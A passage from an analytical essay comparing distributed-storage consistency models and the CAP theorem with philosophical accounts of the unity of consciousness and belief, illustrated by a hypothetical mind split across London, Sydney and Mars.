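But halting can be dangerous. If the mine's pumps stop, the mine may flood, and a lorry that stops halfway across a weak bridge is worse off than one that finishes crossing. So a halt should mean moving to a state that is safe to leave alone, which may take many more actions. If Mars needs 200 actions to shut down the mine, a budget of 50 could run out partway through, so the mind would have to reserve a separate budget for shutting down.

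The choice also depends on how likely it is that Mars has missed an order. Let *p* be the probability that London has issued a stop that Mars hasn't received. Let *H* be the harm done by an hour of digging against orders, and *C* the cost of an hour of needless idleness. Halting is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose London orders a stop about once in ten years, at a random time. By the end of a two-week partition, *p* is about 0.4%, so halting is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 260 times *C*. That might be true of explosions but not of pumping out water.

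This calculation assumes that the silence is unrelated to the reason for a stop. That is reasonable when the Sun blocks the link on a date everyone knew in advance. If the link fails unexpectedly, the same accident may have both broken the transmitter and given London a reason to stop the mine. That possibility makes *p* higher, so Mars should halt more of its work.

Liu and colleagues do not recommend one default for every system, and they warn that counting only forbidden actions leaves out the harm done by refusing legitimate ones. By that count, a mine that never operated would have a perfect record of obeying stop orders. For the example mind, it is probably safer to keep the pumps running through any silence, allow drilling for an agreed period, and forbid explosions as soon as London's permits stop arriving.

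## Whether consistency levels describe unity of experience

If every site obeyed London's stop order, the mind would be acting as one agent, but London, Sydney and Mars would not necessarily share an experience.

### What unity of experience means

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, consider someone who looks at a red book while feeling a pain. There is something it is like to see the book, something it is like to feel the pain, and something it is like to do both at once. This combined experience includes the other two. Bayne and Chalmers call experiences phenomenally unified when a single experience includes them all in this way.

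Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily unified, though they aren't certain of it. If London and Mars are one subject, the thesis implies that their experiences are unified. But it doesn't settle whether they are one subject, so it can't be used to count the subjects in the example mind. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that the thesis is trivially true on every plausible definition of "subject".

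Agreement among replicas is different from unity of experience. Two people can hold exactly the same beliefs about the bridge without sharing an experience, and so could London and Sydney. A single experience can also have conflicting contents. A stick half in water may look bent to someone and feel straight at the same time. Bayne and Chalmers say that the unity they mean doesn't require the contents to be consistent.

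They distinguish it from access unity, which is much closer to what consistency models describe. Two states have access unity if the subject can use their contents together in reports, reasoning and deliberate action. If the bridge's closure is recorded only in London and the lorries' readiness only on Mars, no site can report both facts until a message arrives.

Bayne and Chalmers argue that access unity can fail while experience remains unified. In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. When a tone then signaled which row to report, they got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they averaged only 4.5 letters out of 12. They could access any one row but not all three together, yet there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid.

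In *Phenomenology and the unity of consciousness*, Peebles (2021) rejects this separate kind of unity and analyses the unity of consciousness in terms of access. On that view, consistency models would describe part of what makes an experience unified, whereas on Bayne and Chalmers's view they describe only what each site can do with its information.

### Partial unity

Lockwood, in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, restates a principle from Susan Hurley's lecture *Unity and Objectivity*: if the thought that *p* and the thought that *q* occur in the same consciousness at the same time, so does the thought that *p* and *q*. It may be unclear what counts as the same consciousness, though the principle may seem obvious.

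Unity would be partial if Sydney's feeling of alarm were unified with both London's view of the bridge and Mars's view of the mine, but the two views were not unified with each other.

Bayne and Chalmers suspect partial unity is impossible. They quote Hurley's reply that our failure to imagine it proves little, because there could not be anything it is like to be partially unified. Each view together with the alarm might feel like something, but nobody would have an experience that included all three.

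Concurrency has the same logical pattern. Mars's approval of the convoy was concurrent with both London's news of the closure and London's later note about repairs, but the news happened before the note. Neither relation is transitive, since A can be related to B, and B to C, without A being related to C.

Concurrency and partial unity are alike only in form. Events are concurrent because nothing causally connects them, whereas experiences are unified because something joins them. The news and the note are therefore the only causally connected pair in the concurrency example, while A and C are the only pair in partial unity that nothing joins directly. For this reason, a vector clock could not show that a mind was partially unified.

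### Split-brain patients

The disputed human case is that of patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes showing such a patient the word "TAXABLE" so that "TAX" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ABLE" only the left. The patient says "able" but typically writes "tax" with the left hand. In everyday life, these patients behave almost normally, and their hemispheres seem to share some emotions.

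Philosophers disagree about whether a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, one stream that switches between hemispheres, or one partially unified stream. In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers suggested that the patient might have a fully unified experience but be unable to access all of it at once. Bayne later abandoned this view for the switching view, partly because failures of access are the strongest behavioural evidence that experience is not unified.

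Suppose the patient is also afraid. On the partial-unity view, the patient has one fear, unified with the experience of each half of the word. Defenders of two streams can reply that the patient has two fears with the same content, one in each stream. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two experiences with the same content at the same time.

This resembles the question of whether two sites share one copy of an item or hold two matching replicas. Even linearizability, the strongest consistency model for single items, requires only that replicas behave as if there were one copy, so it does not capture the difference that matters in this dispute.

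### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, asks whether the parts of an experience must exist at the same time. Bennett treats an experience as a set of ingredients, which are physical facts about the system, within a short window of time. There are two possible requirements:

- **Arpeggio:** for every ingredient, there is an instant in the window at which it holds.
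- **Chord:** there is an instant in the window at which every ingredient holds.

In music, an arpeggio is the notes of a chord played one after another. If one ingredient holds only during the first half of the window and another only during the second half, they satisfy Arpeggio but not Chord.

In Bennett's *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), Chord also requires the sites to exchange signals within the window. Otherwise two unconnected neurons could count as parts of one experience because they happened to be in the right states at the same instant.

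Neither requirement corresponds to a consistency level. A mind could be linearizable and still violate Chord because each ingredient ended before the next began. It could also satisfy Chord while its replicas held different beliefs about the bridge, as long as the ingredients overlapped and the signals got through.

### A limit on the size of a moment

The need to exchange signals limits how far apart the sites can be. Bennett's formula is

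*D* ≤ κ*v*θ,

where

- *D* is the greatest distance between any two sites that contribute to the experience,
- *v* is the highest speed at which signals can travel between them,
- θ is the length of the window, and
- κ is a number that depends on which sites must exchange signals directly.

The derivation is short:

1. If two sites must exchange signals directly, a round trip between them has to fit within θ.
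2. At least one leg of the trip then takes no more than θ/2, so the two sites are at most *v*θ/2 apart.
3. Let *h* be the largest number of direct links that a message needs to get from any site to any other. The farthest sites are then at most *h* × *v*θ/2 apart.
4. Setting κ = *h*/2 gives the formula.

If every site exchanges signals only with a central hub, *h* is 2 and κ is 1. If every site exchanges signals directly with every other, *h* is 1 and κ is ½. In Bennett's example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 metres a second, so *v*θ is 0.2 metres. The limit is 0.2 metres with a hub and 0.1 metres with all-to-all exchange. Bennett puts the width of a human brain at about 0.15 metres, which is within the first limit but not the second. A window of 50 milliseconds would raise both limits above the brain's width.

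A direct exchange between London and Sydney would need a window of at least 170 milliseconds, and one between London and Mars would need at least 20 minutes.

#### Ant colonies

Bennett supposes that signals cross an ant colony at about a centimetre a second, the speed of a walking ant, so they would take about 1,000 seconds to cross a colony 10 metres wide. If the ingredients of an experience are events in the ants' nervous systems, which last for milliseconds, the colony is far too large to have a single experience.

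Slower ingredients, such as scent trails, can last for hours, so a small colony could pass the size test. The formula therefore rules out a fast colony-wide experience but not a slow one. Bennett still doubts that the colony would be conscious, because the trails would also have to form the right kind of joint physical state and support some sort of self.

#### AI in data centres

An AI system in a data centre passes the size test easily, because signals make the round trip between its machines in microseconds. But Bennett expects it to fail Chord, because a processor that can activate at most *c* components at once can never satisfy Chord for an experience that needs more than *c* of them active together. Such a processor could still satisfy Arpeggio by activating them in turn.

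The result depends on what counts as an ingredient. A component stops being active when the processor moves on, but a value in memory remains. Bennett also proves that ingredients which last until the end of the window must all overlap at some instant. So if the ingredients were stored values, a processor could calculate them one at a time and still have them all at once. Bennett accepts that real machines aren't perfectly sequential and that it is unclear which scale of activity matters.

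### The evidence for Chord

Bennett cites three kinds of evidence from neuroscience. When researchers flash a picture and then hide it with another, distant brain areas briefly synchronize their rhythms if the person consciously sees the first picture but not if they don't, though local activity is similar in both cases. In dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain causes a strong local response that doesn't spread. Measures of the spread and variety of such responses also track whether someone is awake, asleep or under anaesthetic.

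Bennett says these findings don't prove Chord. They seem to support exchange between brain areas better than they support a single shared instant. A response takes time to spread, so the sleep result would make sense even if the ingredients of an experience were never all present at once.

Bennett also simulated sites that exchange messages with small random delays. The chance of completing every exchange fell to one half at 83% to 100% of the size the formula allows. This confirms that the formula still works with some noise, but the simulation counted a moment as unified only if the exchanges finished, so it couldn't test whether experience requires those exchanges.

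### Testing the premises

Bennett presents the limit as conditional on Chord, but the four steps of the derivation use only the exchange of signals, not Chord's requirement that all the ingredients hold at one instant. Someone could therefore reject that requirement and keep the limit, but they would have no reason to accept the limit if they thought experience required no exchange.

The limit is also looser than it looks. Suppose 1,000 sites form a line and each exchanges signals only with its neighbours. With Bennett's figures, κ is 499.5 and the line could be almost 100 metres long. A signal would take 10 seconds to travel from one end to the other, 500 times as long as the window. The two ends would belong to one moment, although neither could affect the other until long after that moment had ended. Bennett's formula depends on the assumption that unity passes along a chain of links,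 which defenders of partial unity deny.

Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, avoids this problem by requiring the round trip between every pair of sites to fit within the window. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, Sendall estimates a maximum size of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres. London and Sydney would qualify if the window were at least 170 milliseconds, but Earth and Mars would not. Sendall applies this condition only to theories that already require two-way exchange, and doesn't claim that any of them is true.

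#### Whose instant?

Sendall measures each round trip on the clock of the site that starts it, so the condition, unlike Chord, needs no shared instant. Bennett assumes an objective time that advances in steps, and counts two events as simultaneous if they occur at the same step.

The relativity of simultaneity hardly matters within a brain, since light crosses 0.15 metres in half a billionth of a second. But it matters between London and Mars, because any event on Mars between 11:50 and 12:10 is simultaneous with noon in London for some possible observer. If each site's ingredient lasted only a second, observers could disagree about whether the two were ever present at the same time, and so about whether Chord was satisfied. We could adopt a shared clock for both sites, but it would be odd if a convention decided whether an experience had occurred.

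The difficulty disappears when the ingredients last longer. If both last through the same 10 minutes by the sites' own clocks, every observer will find an instant when both are present.

#### Could the window be longer?

The formula allows a mind of any size if its window is long enough. Bennett replies that the window is a physical property of a system, which researchers have to measure. It also can't exceed the lifetime of the ingredients, if their persistence is what makes them overlap. If τ is the lifetime of the shortest-lived ingredient, the window must satisfy

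*D*/(κ*v*) ≤ θ ≤ τ.

Bennett estimates τ at about 50 milliseconds for patterns of activity in a human brain. A 20-minute window would therefore rule out anything like a human visual experience spread between London and Mars, but it might not rule out a mood, or whatever experience there is in holding a plan for an hour.

But Chord doesn't require persistence. Synchronized clocks in London and on Mars could trigger two brief states at an agreed time, midway through a 20-minute window that left time for signals in both directions. Bennett acknowledges that the upper limit applies only when persistence produces the overlap. To exclude the scheduled case, Bennett would have to show that no mechanism could combine the two states over a window that long.

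### No single moment of consciousness

In *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) reject the idea that there is a place or moment at which everything comes together in consciousness. In their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain detect shape, colour and motion at different times, and other processes use and revise the results. Each of these events has a definite time, but none marks the point at which its content becomes conscious.

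They also distinguish the time when the brain represents an event from the time when it represents the event as happening. In their example, a British commander in Calcutta in 1815 hears about the Battle of New Orleans before hearing about the peace treaty that preceded it. The dates on the letters let him put the events in the right order. Similarly, the brain could represent a flash and a bang as simultaneous without representing them at the same time. So if an experience seems to happen all at once, that is weak evidence for Chord.

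Bennett's main worry about giving up Chord is that Arpeggio is too permissive. Over a long enough window, even a rock or a galaxy might satisfy it. But someone who gives up Chord could instead require exchange without a shared instant, or look for contents that later affect memory, speech and action, as Dennett and Kinsbourne do.

#### Orwellian and Stalinesque revisions

Their main example is an illusion in which a red spot flashes and, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot flashes nearby. People report seeing one spot that moves across and turns green halfway. The brain can't have added the change to green until after the second flash, so it is unclear how people could have seen the change before then.

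Two explanations seem possible. In an Orwellian revision, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the person consciously sees two stationary spots, and the brain then replaces the memory with one of movement. In a Stalinesque revision, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the conscious experience until it has added the movement, so the person only ever experiences the edited version.

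Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they see red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press it about equally fast whether or not a green flash follows. This seems to favour the Orwellian explanation, because people press the button too soon for any editing to happen first. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say that the brain detected the red spot unconsciously and started the press before the experience began.

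The two explanations agree about what people say and do, how the experience seems to them, and when each brain event occurs. They differ only about which events come before consciousness and which come after. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which explanation is correct.

#### Rewriting a shared record

Storage systems revise their records in both ways. Bayou resembles the Orwellian case, because a site shows a write at once and may later change its place in the order. Under monotonic prefix consistency, a site shows a write only after its place in the order is final, which resembles the Stalinesque case.

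In storage, however, the difference is real. Sydney's removal had already returned "fuel the lorries", and reordering the shared agenda couldn't change that. A site that waited for the final order would have returned something else, or would not have returned anything yet. Every consistency model relies on such facts about what operations return.

If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, experience has no equivalent of the moment when an operation returns a value. A complete log could show that Mars had "open" available for its reports at 12:04 and "closed" at 12:11, but not when the whole mind became conscious that the bridge had closed, because there would be no such moment.

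## Where the comparison with storage fails

Experience may have no equivalent of the moment when a read returns a value. Belief looks more like storage, but the resemblance depends on several assumptions. Consistency models describe separate items with definite values, which sites read and write in short, identifiable operations. The methods engineers use to enforce these models often also assume that a site can undo a mistake and that a value means the same thing at every site. A mind may violate any of these assumptions, and extending the models can accommodate only some of these violations.

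### Beliefs that depend on one another

When London writes "closed", a storage system changes one item. A mind that took the news seriously would also change its beliefs about when the convoy will arrive, whether it needs a ferry and how far to trust last week's inspection. Some philosophers, called holists, hold the stronger view that a belief's meaning depends on the beliefs around it, so no belief can change entirely alone.

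A mind that stores its beliefs as explicit statements can record these connections. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents share a permanent log of evidence, and each agent stores every belief with a list of the evidence and earlier beliefs that support it. If a belief turns out to be false, the agent withdraws everything that followed from it, then tries to re-derive any withdrawn belief that also had other support.

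In one example, an agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and shuts it down. Restarting the database isn't enough, because the agent still believes it crashed and shuts it down again. In a simulation, agents made an average of 6.4 follow-on mistakes per fault when the system restored only the machines, and 0.15 when it also withdrew the false belief and its consequences. The figures come from one recorded run, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how reliable it is.

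Such a record can't cover knowledge in a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, because no separate part of the network holds the belief about the bridge. Researchers can change a fact by editing the weights, but other facts change with it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an old and fairly small language model. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

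These side effects don't always follow logical connections. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that editing one fact affects another more strongly when the model's internal representations of the two are similar, even if the facts concern unrelated subjects. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and the size of the effect ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. A list of reasons would miss these connections, because the model never inferred one fact from the other. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems in model editing, including a group about the assumption that language models have editable beliefs at all.

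The comparison with storage fails for knowledge held in a mind's weights. Consistency models would apply exactly if the mind treated all its weights as a single item, but they wouldn't show which beliefs its sites still shared. For example, if London and Mars each trained their weights for a month without contact, the models would describe only two concurrent versions of one enormous value.

### Degrees of belief

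A replica can store a degree of belief such as "90%" as easily as "open", but consistency models treat two values only as equal or unequal. If London is 90% confident that the bridge is sound, a reading of 89% on Mars violates linearizability just as much as a reading of 10%.

He and Yu's answer is semantic linearizability, which lets a read return anything within a set distance of the latest write. This is workable, but small errors can add up. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. London writes 90%, Sydney reads 85% and writes that back, and Mars then reads 80%. Both reads are within the tolerance, but Mars is 10 points below London's figure even though no one has learned anything new.

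Small differences can also have large effects. If each site sends lorries whenever its confidence exceeds 50%, a site at 51% will send them while one at 49% will not. For such cases, He and Yu propose testing instead whether the sites would permit the same safety-critical actions.

They also define a weaker guarantee for sites that don't wait. Let *d*₀ be the distance between two sites' beliefs at the start, and *d*ₜ the distance after *t* shared updates. Suppose each update multiplies the distance by at most γ, a number below 1, and adds an average error of at most δ. Then

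E[*d*ₜ] ≤ γᵗ*d*₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ).

If two sites start 80 points apart and each update halves the gap, with errors that average 2 points, the expected gap eventually falls to 4 points or less.

He and Yu assume that updates bring sites closer, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The same evidence can move sites further apart. Suppose London and Mars are both 50% confident that a bridge is sound, and an engineer reports that it is. London trusts the engineer and rises to 80%. Mars thinks the engineer covers up faults and falls to 20%. They agreed before the report, and now they differ by 60 percentage points. The guarantee therefore holds only for sites that already interpret evidence in similar ways.

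### Reads and writes that may not exist

Commenting on Wentworth's post, Maxwell Clarke doubted that low-level reality has anything like key-value memory, in which a system stores each value under a key and retrieves it by that key. Clarke added that brains might be an exception.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) reviews psychological evidence and possible biological mechanisms for a memory that uses one representation to find an item and another to store its content. Such a memory can work differently from a database. In the versions common in machine learning, the system compares a query with every key and returns a blend of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. The answer to a question about one bridge could therefore draw partly on memories of other bridges. A consistency model would have to treat this as a read of the whole memory, so the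 models for single items would not be enough.

Basic physics has no reads or writes, but that is not a serious objection by itself. Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that even a processor's reads and writes are not indivisible events. Engineers can still use the terms because, within known limits, chips behave as if they were.

The comparison requires a mind to behave as storage does, and we can't assume that it does. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) survey the analogy between language-model systems and computers, in which the text a model can process at once corresponds to main memory. They warn that resemblance is not identity, and that an analogy is only a metaphor if it yields no testable predictions.

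We could test this by telling London that the bridge has closed and then questioning Sydney repeatedly. If Sydney's answers switch cleanly from "open" to "closed", we can reasonably say that a read returned the new value. If they shift gradually over an hour, or depend on the wording of the question, there may be no fact about when Sydney first read the new value. In that case, we could still use happened-before to describe which events might have influenced Sydney, but we couldn't classify the history as linearizable or merely causal.

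### Thoughts that outlast their inputs

Consistency models for hardware assume that operations take a limited time and that the system can determine in advance what each one will read. As Khan points out, neither is true of an agent that reasons for a long time. Linearizability also becomes much less demanding when operations are long, because an operation may take effect at any instant between its start and its end. If Mars deliberates from noon to one o'clock and the bridge closes and reopens twice in that hour, a decision based on any of those states would be linearizable.

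The deliberation is better treated as a transaction that contains many short reads and must be serializable. But an ordinary database can enforce serializability only for the data it manages, and an agent's reasons often come from elsewhere.

#### Cognitive serializability

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, later proposed cognitive serializability to cover the other reasons. Their example is a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, looks up a supplier's certificate, applies a spending policy and checks that a manager has approved the order. Any of these can change while the agent reasons. Checking that the certificate is unaltered isn't enough, because the organization that issued it can withdraw it without changing the document.

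Cognitive serializability requires the completed actions to fit one serial order. For each action, there must also be an instant when every input the agent saw, whether data, evidence, policy or authority, is still current. The inputs must then stay unchanged until the system has permanently recorded the action. An outside organization can help by reserving its current answer for a particular transaction.

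A weaker version lets an action go ahead after its inputs have changed, if a new check approves it against all the current values together. Checking each change separately could approve an unsafe action. Suppose London plans to send 60 lorries over a bridge that already has 20 on it and can hold 100. The plan would still be safe if the number on the bridge rose to 40, or if the limit fell to 80, but not if both happened.

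He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated purchasing agents. When inputs changed in 20% of transactions, the strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker version 92.8%. The checks added an average of 3.2 milliseconds. He and Yu report that the prototype handled all 28 of their test cases correctly, but in one case it approved an order of 60 with existing commitments of 45 and a limit of 80, on the false grounds that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same figures as an example of an order that the check should reject.

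Distance would make the method freeze permissions for much longer. If Mars asks London at noon to reserve a permission, London freezes it at 12:10, Mars acts at 12:20 and London gets the receipt at 12:30. Nobody can change the permission during the 20 minutes it is frozen. If the link fails before the receipt arrives, London has to keep the permission frozen until the link returns, because it can't tell whether Mars has acted.

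Cognitive serializability also leaves out much of what makes a decision sound:

- It doesn't cover knowledge in a model's weights, unless that knowledge passes through a channel the system records.
- It doesn't establish that the evidence is true. London can reserve an engineer's report that the bridge is open, but it can't reserve the bridge.
- It doesn't show that the decision follows from its inputs. The system records everything the agent saw, not what influenced it.
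- It relies on a trusted gate through which every input and action must pass. If the gate misses an input that matters, the guarantee no longer applies.

He and Yu prove a more general limit by reasoning much like that behind the CAP theorem. If the gate can't distinguish two situations and an action is valid in only one of them, the gate can never approve that action without risking a mistake. So this extension repairs the assumption about short operations only for reasons that the mind can list and someone can keep from changing.

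### Actions that no one can undo

Some methods for keeping replicas consistent, such as Bayou's reordering and optimistic concurrency control, depend on undoing work, but a mind can't undo a lorry's trip across the bridge or an explosion in the mine.

However, the definitions of the consistency models don't require actions to be reversible. A linearizable write is final as soon as it takes effect. Irreversible actions therefore limit which methods a mind can use, but the models still apply. The mind has to coordinate before it acts, or accept that it can only make amends afterwards.

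Database engineers sometimes pair each step of a long task with another step that compensates for it. Similarly, if Mars broke a promise to a haulier, it could pay compensation. That might settle the debt, but it wouldn't return things to how they were before the promise, because the haulier may already have turned down other work.

### The same words with different meanings

Suppose sites in London and Sydney both store "the convoy leaves at 3 o'clock". Their replicas match exactly, but one site uses London time and the other uses Sydney time, so the lorries leave about ten hours apart. Naming the time zone fixes this. Differences in what two sites count as "safe" or "urgent" are harder to find, especially if the sites run different language models.

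In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, He and Yu convert each site's beliefs into a common measure of what they mean in practice, then compare the results. They suggest several ways to do this, including fixed rules, a trained classifier and a human reviewer.

Another option is to represent each belief as a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists. But the procedure for finding contradictions skips any two beliefs whose lists are close enough together. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" concern the same subject in nearly the same words, so their lists could be close enough for the procedure to miss the contradiction.

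Whichever method the mind uses, something has to interpret the beliefs. If each site does its own checking, the checkers may understand a sentence differently. If one checker serves every site, it applies a single interpretation, but a site may still act on a different one. The mind could instead test whether its sites respond in the same way to many situations. That may be enough for coordinating convoys, though two sites that have passed every test so far can still respond differently to the next situation. Consistency models rest on the assumption that identical values are the same belief, and no extension of them can guarantee that this is true.

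### Why there is no single scale of unity

Even where all the assumptions hold, consistency levels don't provide a single scale from divided to unified. Jepsen's guide arranges the common models as a branching map with strict serializability at the top. One family of models below it covers single items and another covers transactions, and some transaction models can't be ranked against each other.

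Two of these are snapshot isolation and repeatable read. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as they were at one moment, and two concurrent transactions can't both change the same item. London and Sydney could still each remove a different guard from the rota and leave nobody on duty.

Repeatable read prevents this by protecting every item that a transaction has read, but it doesn't protect searches. London could search for today's convoys and find none. Sydney could then add a convoy and update the daily total to one, and London could read that total. Snapshot isolation forbids that result, because both of London's reads would reflect the same moment. A mind that might leave the bridge unguarded is neither more nor less unified than one that might see a total that includes a convoy its search didn't find.

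The levels also apply separately to different items. One mind might have linearizable beliefs on 900 of 1,000 topics but goals that are not linearizable, while another has linearizable goals and little else that is. To rank the two by unity, we would have to decide how much each item matters. Counting items wouldn't help, because the count depends on how we divide them. A mind could store a timetable as one item or as a hundred. Comparing sites two at a time can also mislead us, because every pair can agree even when no plan is possible for all the sites together.

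Consistency models describe when changes become visible and in what order. They don't require the stored beliefs to be true or the sites to share goals. Two chess players can use a linearizable board, where each sees every move as soon as the other makes it, while trying to beat each other. Conversely, someone whose phone and laptop have different copies of the same shopping list is still one person with one set of plans. So strong consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for being one agent.

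### Loose uses of the CAP theorem

Some writers apply the CAP theorem directly to cognition. In one abstract, Wilson Bilkovich claims that the same three-way trade-off governs all of biology and that language models always prioritize availability over consistency. He classes them as "AP", which supposedly explains why they produce answers even about fictitious subjects. He classes animals and most humans as "CA", but says humans can reach a demanding "CP" state through introspection. Bilkovich announces an article that will make the case, but the abstract contains no argument or data.

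An invented answer about a fictitious subject is false, but it is not a stale read, because no site had written a correct answer that failed to reach the model. *Position* (2025) also points out that a language model keeps no record from one interaction to the next unless someone supplies the earlier text again. The model may therefore contradict itself even though no message was lost.

Suppose a thousand machines run copies of the same language model, and nobody changes the weights while it is in use. Every copy has the same weights and can use them without contacting the others, so the weights are both consistent and available by the CAP theorem's definitions, even during a partition. The theorem forces a choice between the two only when someone can write to a shared item.

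The label "CA" is also wrong if it means that animals have chosen to do without partition tolerance, since they can't choose whether partitions occur.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) is more careful. It describes the CAP theorem correctly and presents its own version as a conjecture by analogy. The conjecture concerns questions whose premises leave more than one answer open, such as whether a scholarship should go to a student with better grades or one with greater financial need. Venugopal proposes that no reply to such a question can be correct, unbiased and decisive at once, where "correct" means that the premises logically imply the answer.

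But if the premises allow two answers, they imply neither, so a decisive reply is already incorrect in this sense. The contradiction doesn't depend on bias. The remedy also differs, because in the CAP theorem the missing fact exists at another site and would settle the question if a message got through, while the rule for awarding the scholarship may not exist until someone chooses it.

Other versions share little more than the name with the original theorem. In *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025), CAP stands for coverage, accuracy and performance. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) compares its limit on models that process long texts to CAP because both rule out having three desirable properties together. It acknowledges that the proofs use different methods, but repeats the "two out of three" summary that Brewer criticized.

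| Source | C, or its replacement | A, or its replacement | P, or its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CAP theorem | linearizability for one item | every request to a working site gets a response | messages between sites may be lost |
| Bilkovich | internal consistency | always having an answer | no stated equivalent for a language model |
| Venugopal | an answer that the premises imply | a decisive answer | a question with several possible answers |
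| *Deep Manifold Part 2* | coverage | accuracy | performance |

Some of these trade-offs may be real, but Gilbert and Lynch's proof doesn't support them, because it depends on two sites that can't exchange messages. CAP does apply to an AI agent that keeps replicas of its memory in London and on Mars. Even then, whoever designs the agent's memory chooses whether the agent waits or gives a stale answer, and the same language model could work with either.
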